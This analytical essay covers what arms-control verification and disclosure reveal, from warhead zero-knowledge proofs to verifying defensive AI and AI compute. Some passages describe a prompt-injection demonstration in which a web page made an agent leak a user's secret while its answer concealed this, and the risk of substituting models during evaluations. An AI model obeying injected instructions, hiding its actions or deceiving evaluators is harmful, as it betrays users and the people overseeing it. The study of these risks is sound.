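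A barrier could also have limited what the United States would reveal under its 2011 offer to let Russia measure an interceptor. A jointly built machine could have taken the radar data and displayed only whether the interceptor flew slower than 5 km/s. This would have required a test that Russia's own sensors could not watch, and proof that the interceptors in Europe were the same as the one in the test.

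### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented them for mathematical statements, and *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a physical version that would confirm that two warheads were the same without revealing their design. Philippe and his co-authors then tested the idea.

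Inspectors could compare two warheads by firing neutrons through them and recording the patterns on the other side, but those patterns would reveal how the host builds its warheads. To prevent this, the host prepares the detectors in private. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and each detector keeps a running total.

Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end with about 1,200 bubbles. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in one detector and 400 in another, the host puts 500 bubbles in the first and 800 in the second in advance. When the inspectors expose a genuine warhead, both detectors end with about 1,200, the same as if there had been no warhead and no preparation. *ZKPs* (2020) compares this to laying a photographic positive over its negative, which produces flat grey. The random variation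 in the counts also reveals nothing about the warhead, because the inspectors could have predicted it.

A dishonest host could present a fake warhead with detectors prepared to match it. To catch this, the inspectors need at least one reference warhead that they believe is genuine, perhaps from a deployed missile they choose. The host brings a set of detectors for each warhead, and the inspectors randomly choose which set to use with each warhead.

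Suppose there are ten warheads, and all except the reference are fake. The host prepares nine sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The fraud succeeds for certain only if the inspectors happen to give the right set to the reference, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If each test also has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the chance of getting away with it is

1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19.

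A second independent test reduces this to about 4%.

The experiment used blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads, with seven detectors and a cover to hide the arrangement. When the blocks matched the reference, the readings looked like random variation around the agreed total. Three of the four altered arrangements were easy to detect. The fourth, with one aluminium block in place of a steel one, produced a difference that would arise by chance 1.3% of the time. The researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for differences that small. They also recommended further work with nuclear materials.

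The method proves that objects match without revealing what they look like inside. Both sides still have to trust that nobody has swapped the reference warhead. The host also has to prepare the detectors correctly, because a mismatch leaves a pattern that reveals something about the warhead. This risk discourages the host from cheating, but an honest mistake would also reveal information.

A similar comparison might confirm that the interceptors at a base are the same model as one inspectors have seen in a test. It would not show how well that model works, and it could miss a software change that made the interceptor more capable.

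### Sealed records

A state can also use a cryptographic commitment to fix the contents of a record now and reveal them later. It combines the record with a random number, calculates a short code from them and sends the code to its rival. The rival can't work out the record from the code, and the code prevents the state from later substituting a different record.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes using these codes to track warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner seals an entry listing the time, place, operation and other details. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted amount of time. The rival periodically chooses entries and asks to see particular fields. Each entry contains the code of the previous one, so the owner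 can't secretly rewrite a warhead's history. The system combines American and Russian methods of calculating the codes, so neither country has to rely on the other's.

The sealed entries hide even the number of warheads until the rival starts opening them. But each opening can reveal more than the fields it covers. If the rival learns that a warhead underwent maintenance in Texas and sees the link to the previous entry, he knows that the warhead was already there, because maintenance doesn't move it. He may also connect other entries by comparing them with satellite images. The timing of the entries could give something away too, since the owner has to send one whenever something happens. A sudden burst might mean that its forces were on the move.

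A state could use sealed records to prove that it defends three of ten sites without saying which. Each night it would seal one envelope per site, marking three of them "defended", and prove that there were exactly three without opening any. The rival would choose four envelopes, and inspectors would immediately visit those sites. If the state had no batteries at all, the rival would have a 5 in 6 chance of choosing at least one false envelope. If the state had two batteries instead of three, that chance would be only 40%, so the rival would need to repeat the check on other nights.

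Until the batteries moved, the rival would know whether each of the four sites had a defence. The state could avoid this through delayed release, opening the envelopes a month later, when the rival could compare them with his old satellite images. This would hide tonight's locations if the state chose the sites at random each night, and it would still discourage false declarations if the batteries were visible in the images. Delay would not protect the valley that the radar doesn't cover, because the gap would still be there a month later.

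None of these methods shows that the original record is true. Perry argues that the American and Russian warhead databases are reliable because mistakes could lead to lost weapons and because foreign intelligence services might notice inconsistencies. These are good reasons to expect a country to keep track of its warheads, but they are less convincing if it wants to leave a few out of the official database.

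### Neutral inspectors and Drexler's controls

A neutral inspector can look into questions that a machine or a sealed record was not designed to answer. But he has to see the sensitive facts to do so, and a spy on his team could learn all of them. Both sides therefore have to trust him, which Iraq could not do once the CIA had infiltrated the UN inspections.

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler proposes combining several controls on information instead of relying on one inspector or machine. He has mostly domestic policing in mind, but the table shows how the country with 30 air-defence batteries might use these controls with its neighbour.

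| Control | Possible use | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Photographs show the mounts but not their surroundings | Shadows or soil that identify the site |
| Query filtering | The neighbour can ask about range but not about hit rates | Several permitted answers that together reveal a forbidden one |
| Rate control | Inspectors visit four batteries a year | Most of the locations after several years, if the batteries are fixed |
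| Time windows | Locations of mobile batteries become available after a month | Habits, such as a site that always has a battery |
| Pattern discovery | AI searches the full records in a secure facility and reports only signs of an attack | What the system knows, if it raises an alarm |
| Revocable permissions | Detailed records open only if both governments and a neutral body use their keys | Anything the neighbour saw before the host withdrew permission |

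The controls have to be used together. Suppose a rival can ask only whether an interceptor's speed is above or below a figure the rival chooses. If the rival knows the speed is between 3 and 6 km/s, it can ask about 4.5 first and then keep halving the range. Five answers will give the speed to within 0.1 km/s. A single question with a threshold fixed by treaty would reveal much less.

Drexler notes that Cold War agreements already used some of these controls. At Votkinsk, inspectors could open only eight canisters a year, which was a form of rate control, and they could use CargoScan to answer only a narrow question. He expects larger systems to be complex and hard to keep reliable, and suggests letting both sides examine how the controls work. That seems safe if the system's security depends only on secret keys, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Negotiators may find it harder to build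 trust than to build the technology, as they did at Votkinsk, where they argued for weeks about a single machine.

### When an average gives away a site

A state could publish only an average, which may be enough to deter a rival who doesn't know which site is weakest. But a rival can sometimes work out one site's rate by comparing two averages. Suppose a state reports that its ten sites let through 12% of attacks on average. The next month it leaves out a site whose radar needs repairs, and reports an average of 10% for the other nine. If those nine sites' rates haven't changed, the missing site lets through 30%, because the ten rates add up to 120 and the nine to 90.

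Even if the state had rounded both averages to the nearest whole number, a rival could still have worked out that the missing site's rate was between about 20% and 40%, well above the others. Publishing averages only for groups of at least five sites would not have helped either, because both groups are larger than that.

Statistical agencies have the same problem with census figures. One solution is differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006 and the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census. The publisher adds random noise to each figure, with a scale of

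(largest effect one site could have on the figure) ÷ ε.

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller value gives more protection but makes the figure less accurate. With the most common kind of noise, the scale of the noise equals the average size of the error.

Any site could in principle let through between 0% and 100% of attacks. One site can therefore change an average over ten sites by up to 10 percentage points, but an average over 1,000 sites by at most 0.1. The table shows the effect at ε = 1 when the true average is 12%.

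| Number of sites | Average error | Where the published figure would fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | −18% to 42% |
| 30 | 3.3 points | 2% to 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 11.7% to 12.3% |

The figure for ten sites is almost useless, while the one for 1,000 is accurate enough for most purposes. Aggregate disclosure therefore suits many small defences better than a few large ones. The United States keeps its ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles at two bases, so an average over them would need noise of 50 points.

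Totals can be easier to publish than success rates. The country with 30 batteries has 720 missiles, and removing one battery would change the total by 24. At ε = 1, the published total would be off by 24 missiles on average, or about 3%, so a neighbour could still see roughly how large the network was.

The choice of ε limits how much a rival can learn about any one site. At ε = 1, changing that site's figures can make a published result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If the rival initially thinks a site is equally likely to be weak or strong, the published average can make him at most 73% sure that it is weak. In the earlier example with two sites, he needed to be more than 75% sure before an attack costing 50 was worthwhile. But a second figure published at ε = 1 could make him 88% sure. The state therefore has to set one limit for everything it publishes together, and add more noise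 to each figure if it wants to publish more.

Differential privacy protects facts about individual sites but not weaknesses they share. If 1,000 sites use the same radar and it misses the same kind of drone, an accurate average of how often those drones get through will reveal the problem at all of them. The method works best when there are many defences and they are independent of each other.

The noise also makes the figure harder to trust, because a state whose true average was 12% could publish 8% and blame any later discrepancy on the noise. In principle, a state could seal the figures for each site and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had calculated the average correctly and drawn the noise at random. The rival would still need a way to check that the sealed figures were true.

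### What a true proof can leave out

A state can prove a fact about every system it declares and still have others it has not declared. In March 1990, the same month as the argument over CargoScan, news emerged that East Germany had secretly kept 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned the superpowers from having. According to the Los Angeles Times, Moscow said it did not have to destroy them because it had transferred them before the treaty took effect and no longer owned them. If that was true, inspectors at Votkinsk could not have found the missiles, however well their instruments worked, because the missiles had already left.

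American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations but, as Coe and Vaynman explain, the negotiators thought inspections would detect enough cheating to make the treaty worthwhile. They could accept the risk partly because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the military balance much. A rival would need more complete evidence if a few hidden systems could decide a war.

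Hidden defences matter more when a state wants to prove a maximum than when it wants to prove a minimum. A state trying to deter an attack wants to show that it has at least three batteries, which is still true if it has hidden a fourth. But a neighbour that relies on nuclear retaliation wants to know that the state has no more than, say, 30 interceptors, and inspecting those 30 can't rule out a 31st in a warehouse.

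To check that a state has no more than a certain number of interceptors, inspectors could watch the factories that make a part every interceptor needs and tag each new interceptor. Any untagged interceptor that they or a satellite later found would be a violation. This extends the method used at Votkinsk. It would miss interceptors built before the inspectors arrived or at a factory they didn't know about. Inspectors would also need a right to visit undeclared sites, where managed access could protect the host's other secrets. These measures can make it harder to build up a hidden stock, but they can't prove that there isn't one.

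A state might also prove the wrong fact. The length of a second stage could show whether a missile from Votkinsk was an SS-20, but three decades later the United States and Russia disagreed about the range of a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range put it outside the INF Treaty and refused to let Americans inspect it, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reports. Even an inspection might not have settled the matter, because a missile's range depends on its engine and how much fuel it carries, and inspectors may not be able to judge these from the outside. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Proof of an American interceptor's speed in 2012 would also have done little to reassure Russia about later, faster ones.

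The choice of what to prove can itself reveal a gap. If a state offers proof that it can stop nine out of ten kinds of attack, its rival will wonder about the tenth. The state could avoid this by offering less, but then it might not reassure anyone. The two governments could instead agree in a treaty on a list of questions that both must answer. But a government that knew about a gap would try to keep the question about it off the list, and its rival might notice which question it was resisting.

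## What would disclosure about defensive AI expose, and what limited forms are proposed?

Defensive AI systems detect attacks, block them or repair the damage, in computer networks or physical defences. Drexler's plan in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* requires rivals to check such systems, and what they would learn depends on how each system works.

An AI system that guards the computer network of a national power grid might learn from past traffic what normal activity looks like, give every new connection a suspicion score between 0 and 100, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the network handles a million connections a day, almost all of them harmless, and the staff can investigate about 100 alarms a day, the operators have to set the threshold high enough that only one harmless connection in 10,000 raises an alarm. A lower threshold would catch stealthier intruders,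 but if false alarms rose to one in 1,000, the staff would have about 1,000 to investigate every day.

### What a rival could learn about the grid's defence

| Fact | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers the system learned in training) | How the system would score any connection he might make |
| Detection threshold | How suspicious he can look without raising an alarm |
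| Training data | Which attacks the operators know about |
| Coverage | Which substations and control rooms the system doesn't watch |
| Computing capacity | How much traffic would overload it |
| Update schedule | How long a weakness is likely to last |

Disclosing which substations a defensive AI doesn't monitor would be as dangerous as disclosing a valley that radar doesn't cover. Disclosing computing capacity is more like disclosing the number of interceptors. A state with plenty of spare capacity might deter attacks by publishing the figure, but a state with little would reveal how much traffic a rival needs to send to overwhelm its defenses.

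If a defensive system was trained on records of real intrusions, disclosing those records could inadvertently show a rival which of its own past operations were detected. The rival could search the records, abandon the methods used in any operations it found there, and reuse the methods from those that were missing, since they probably went unnoticed.

A rival may also be able to estimate facts that the operators keep secret. If a published budget shows how many people investigate alarms, and he knows roughly how much traffic the grid carries, he can work out how rarely the system must raise an alarm for those people to keep up, and so how much odd behaviour it has to ignore. He might also infer from an unscheduled update that the operators have noticed something.

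None of the six facts would reassure him much, because he mainly wants to know whether the same system could break into his own grid. An AI that looks for weak points in one network may be able to find them in another. The closest equivalent to an anti-aircraft launcher's fixed mount would be a physical limit on where the system can send data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring AI computers at the point where their data centre connects to the outside world, instead of inspecting individual chips. Inspectors who monitored the grid's defensive system this way might be able to see whether it was contacting foreign networks, and they would not have to learn its threshold to do so.

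### Why a learned defence is harder to show safely

Researchers who test AI defences have repeatedly found that attackers do better when they know how a defence works. Some defences that looked strong against uninformed attackers failed once the researchers designed attacks tailored to them.

A copy of the weights is especially useful to an attacker because he can practise on it. Suppose one intrusion in 1,000 gets past the grid's system. An attacker experimenting on the real network would set off an average of 999 alarms before he succeeded. With a copy on his own computers, he could make 5,000 attempts in private, with a 99% chance that at least one would work, and then use only a successful one on the grid.

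This also makes a published success rate less meaningful. The operators could truthfully announce that their system detects 99.9% of intrusions, but that figure is an average over many attempts, and a rival with a copy of the system would choose an attempt from the 0.1% it misses.

Many organisations may use the same system and so share its weaknesses. Suppose a rival attacks 200 power companies in the same way, and the attack has a 1% chance of getting past any one system. If the companies built their systems independently, the rival gets into two of them on average. If they all use the same system, there is a 99% chance that the rival gets into none and a 1% chance of getting into all 200. The average is still two, so publishing that figure would not help the public judge the risk of a national blackout. A rival who learned that all the companies used the same system would know that finding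 one weakness was enough.

Inspectors also have little to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no physical measurement equivalent to the neutron counts that let inspectors tell apart missiles covered by the INF Treaty, and that research into the internal workings of AI models cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Hall and colleagues point out that experts can often study a model only by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. An inspector would therefore have to test the grid's system to learn what it does, which is also how an attacker would look for its weaknesses.

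The version tested might not be the one that guards the grid. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine commercial AI providers and found that outsiders generally couldn't verify that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving to customers. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the danger that someone will substitute a weaker model during an evaluation. A state might show a weaker version of its defensive system to a rival that feared strong defences, or a stronger version to one it wanted to deter.

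### What quick retraining changes

The owner of a learned defence may be able to repair it quickly, which is a large advantage over radars and interceptors. The state with the hidden valley might need three years to build another radar. If the grid's operators can retrain their system in three days, a rival who learns about a weakness has far less time to use it. In practice the operators would need longer, because they would have to check that the new version didn't cut off the power by mistake.

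Retraining might also let the operators show a rival an old version of the system, much as a state might reveal where its mobile batteries were a month ago. This is safe only if the new version has lost the old one's weaknesses. If each monthly retraining removed a fifth of the remaining weaknesses, 26% of the original ones would remain after six months and 7% after a year. Retraining could easily remove fewer if each version learns from mostly the same data. Researchers have often found that an input that fools one model also fools others that do the same job.

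Frequent updates also make reassurance harder to maintain. A launcher bolted to concrete last year is probably still there, but an inspector who examined the grid's system last week can't be sure the same system is running today. If the operators retrain it every week, his findings are less useful for an attack but also less useful as proof, which gives his government a reason to ask for continuous access.

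### Why better analysis makes totals more revealing

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks that demands for more access tend to lead to further demands. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is mainly about the training of powerful AI models. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. The agreement would not stop either side from developing AI, but it would reduce the risk of surprise. He thinks both might accept it if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect this would have no reason to warn its rival.

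To check a declared run, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis and which sites do military work.

Daley accepts that better technology can help inspectors learn what they need from less data, but the same analysis can extract other secrets from data that looks harmless. A series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival who combined them with satellite images, electricity use and hiring at the laboratory might be able to predict when the laboratory's next model would appear. The rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools.

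The grid's defence can illustrate this. Suppose the state publishes how many intrusions the system detects each week, usually about 5,000. The staff quietly watch some intruders instead of blocking them, so a rival can't tell directly whether they have noticed him. He tries a new method 100 times a week and looks for a rise in the total. A rise of 100 would mean that the system had detected every attempt, but the total varies for other reasons, and his forecasts of it are typically off by 200. To measure the rise to within 25, he has to average the figures over

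(200 ÷ 25)² = 64 weeks.

If better analysis reduces the rival's forecasting error to 50, he needs only (50 ÷ 25)² = 4 weeks. He now learns in a month what used to take him more than a year, even though the state publishes no more than before.

#### Daley's feedback loop

In Daley's account, a government that fears such inferences gives its rival less data. The rival becomes less sure that the government is complying, and either analyses the data harder or asks for more access. Both responses make the government more afraid of what it is revealing. Opponents of the agreement in each country point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter verification, which requires still more access. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement less likely.

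He takes the point about domestic opponents from Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

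The loop is plausible, but Daley supports it with reasoning and historical parallels, not measurements. Better analysis makes a given amount of data both more reassuring and more dangerous, so whether an agreement becomes harder depends on which effect is larger. His argument is weaker for statistics published with differential privacy, which works however good the rival's analysis is, and stronger for things like electricity use, which a rival may be able to observe independently.

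Some technical work supports his main point. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that when laboratories share powerful computers, the timing of their jobs can reveal a research strategy even if nobody can see the data or the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that readings of a chip's power, temperature, memory and activity can show whether it is training a model, without access to the model or its data. The two findings are compatible because readings that hide what a chip is working on can still show when it is working.

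*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) offers more direct evidence that giving assurance also means exposing information. It tests a monitor that compares the electric current flowing into a chip with recordings of the work its owner has declared. The monitor worked when it had recordings of all the declared work. When a recording was missing, it sometimes raised alarms almost continuously while that work ran. With other recordings missing, the problem could go unnoticed, so a lack of alarms did not prove that the monitor was working. A state that ran secret military jobs on the same chips would have to supply recordings of those too, or accept alarms that its rival might interpret as cheating. The experiment used one chip and a small model, so it shows how the problem arises but not how serious it would be in a large data centre.

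National-scale monitoring would collect many kinds of data that a rival could combine. A proposal in AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, would have an international organisation gather figures on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Unusual figures would trigger inspections automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This would make violations harder to ignore. But the grid figures could also help an attacker, so governments would have to decide how much detail to hand over.

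### Limiting what an inspector takes away

Daley's answer to the loop is "filterability", the requirement that a monitoring system separate the one fact it is meant to establish from everything else it could reveal. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone uses the system, experts should test how much it leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other information.

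There is limited evidence that this is possible. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he says it doesn't show that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state. A real regime might have to cover much more. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that verifiers might check, including details of training runs, safety test results and how people use a system. Daley also accepts that no agreed procedure can stop a rival from drawing conclusions from its own spies and satellites.

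One way to limit leakage is to let an inspector ask only a few simple questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads confidential material on secure hardware and answers true-or-false questions about it. According to the paper's calculations, capping the number of questions can limit a dishonest inspector to about 80 bits of information per session, equivalent to the answers to about 80 yes-or-no questions.

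This would protect the weights of the grid's system well. If the system has a billion weights of 16 bits each, an inspector would need 200 million sessions to copy them. But he needs only 7 bits to learn its alarm threshold to the nearest whole number, and 8 bits to learn which one of the 200 substations is unwatched. He could get both in the first session, with 65 bits left. Limiting the amount of information protects large secrets much better than small ones, and the gaps in a defence are usually small secrets.

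#### Checking what the inspector passed on

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that does part of what Daley wants, though for customers of AI services. It records every message an AI agent sends before the message leaves, so the customer can check the record later. In a demonstration with invented data, hidden instructions on a web page tricked an agent into sending a user's secret to an outsider. The agent's final answer gave only some opening hours, but the record showed that it had sent the secret.

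A state could use a similar record to see what information an AI inspector had given a rival, but only after the rival had received it. The grid's operators might still have time to retrain their system, but the record would be of little use to the air force with the hidden valley.

The state would also have to trust the equipment that kept the record. According to *Privacy Foundations*, secure hardware can prove that a particular program ran, but not that the program enforced the right rules about disclosure. Tests can show that a system leaks more than its designers claimed, but they can't prove that it is safe, because someone may later find a better attack. MIRI adds that today's AI chips may not be secure enough against the best-equipped states.

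*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, describes a system meant to avoid relying on chips that both sides trust. The system would add monitoring devices to the network cables of existing data centres, repeat some of the calculations to check that the results match, and physically guard the equipment. The paper invites other researchers to say where they disagree, so it is better evidence of what designers are trying to build than of what rivals would accept.

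*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets. This would work for laboratories that train new models, but it would help less with a defensive system, because the secret an attacker wants is in the system itself.

Daley thinks experts from both sides should start testing monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. For sensitive tests, they could publish the conclusions and keep the methods secret. An earlier group of scientists developed much of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty this way, but it took them two decades, and Daley doubts there is that much time for AI.

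### Deterrence that depends on weak defences

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) favours keeping states' AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, whereas most verification proposals treat any weakness an inspector finds as a disadvantage to the inspected state. The paper argues that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

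The ABM Treaty helped ensure that each superpower's missiles could get through the other's defences, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest similar understandings against fortifying data centres. Each state would have to promise to leave a gap in its defences, a promise the United States refused to give Russia.

The strategy also calls for more openness about data centres. A state that can't tell what a rival's data centre is doing might sabotage one that only runs consumer services. Inspections would help it tell such a centre from one being used in a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an approach they call "speculative but increasingly plausible", in which AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the centre was developing a dangerous model.

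This combination makes some sense for physical attacks. Satellites can already see large data centres, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would add years to construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Inspectors who visited a data centre would therefore reveal little about whether a missile could hit it. They would mainly show what it was for, and knowing that might prevent an attack.

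Cyberattacks are harder to fit into the strategy because states also need strong computer security for other reasons. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to stop terrorists from stealing AI models, so a data centre would have to keep out thieves while remaining open to sabotage by a rival's intelligence services. A defensive AI system like the grid's might keep out both, and the rival could then see an ordinary security measure as preparation for a bid for dominance.

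States would also struggle to prove they could carry out a cyberattack. The strategy requires that each side's readiness to sabotage the other be common knowledge. A state can display a missile without making it useless, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, its rival will repair the flaw. It can make the threat without giving details, but so could a state that lacks the ability. A state could rely on missiles instead, but the risk of war would be much greater.

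### What AI companies may hold back

AI companies already disclose some of their safety measures and hide others. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years.

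The same year, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also allowed companies to redact their published safety plans but let the state's attorney general and homeland security officials request a nearly unredacted version. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office full reports about their most capable models, but can publish summaries that omit anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

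Companies can also disclose more to selected outsiders. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, outside experts review some of its risk reports with few or no redactions. A company could go further and let evaluators work inside its offices, where they could question staff and test models before release. They could then judge whether a redaction hid a real weakness or only something embarrassing. They would also learn enough about the safeguards to help someone get around them, so the company would have to choose its evaluators carefully.

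These arrangements work reasonably well because the person who reads the full version is unlikely to attack the company. An attorney general can punish a company that lies, and a company can sue an evaluator who leaks its secrets. Outsiders may still not be convinced. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage writes that voluntary commitments have not yet made the AI industry's claims credible, citing public distrust and policymakers' interest in going further.

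### What would change between rival states

A state most wants to hide its gaps from a rival government, so neither side could hand over the full version. A neutral body could read it, but only if both sides trusted that body. There would also be no court to punish a state that lied or an inspector who leaked. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what should happen if one caught the other cheating.

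Redactions would also reveal information. If a power company publishes a safety plan and says it has removed two pages about detecting intruders "to protect cybersecurity", most readers learn nothing useful, but a rival who already suspects a weakness may learn enough to act, as in the two-site example.

Harack, writing in Lawfare in April 2026, is hopeful that cryptography could let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without exposing their secrets. One government could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result was correct. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects companies to help develop such tools but doubts that industry will make them as secure as states demand in arms control. A method that protects a company's trade secrets might therefore still be too risky for a defence ministry.

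Companies could also resist an agreement between states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest data centres, and says an international agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Allies would find it easier to share sensitive information, but an agency without China could do little to reassure either China or the United States about the other.

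Promises that require no disclosure are much easier to agree on. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could do so without showing each other any systems, but the statement gave neither government a way to check what the other had built.

A state that offers such promises but refuses inspections will look suspicious. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if a check demonstrably reveals nothing an institution has good reason to hide, refusing it amounts to admitting guilt. The rule is reasonable when that condition holds, but it did not hold for the inspections Saddam Hussein resisted. It doesn't yet hold for the grid's defence either, because nobody has shown that a check could be done without revealing the threshold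 and the list of unwatched substations to a determined rival.
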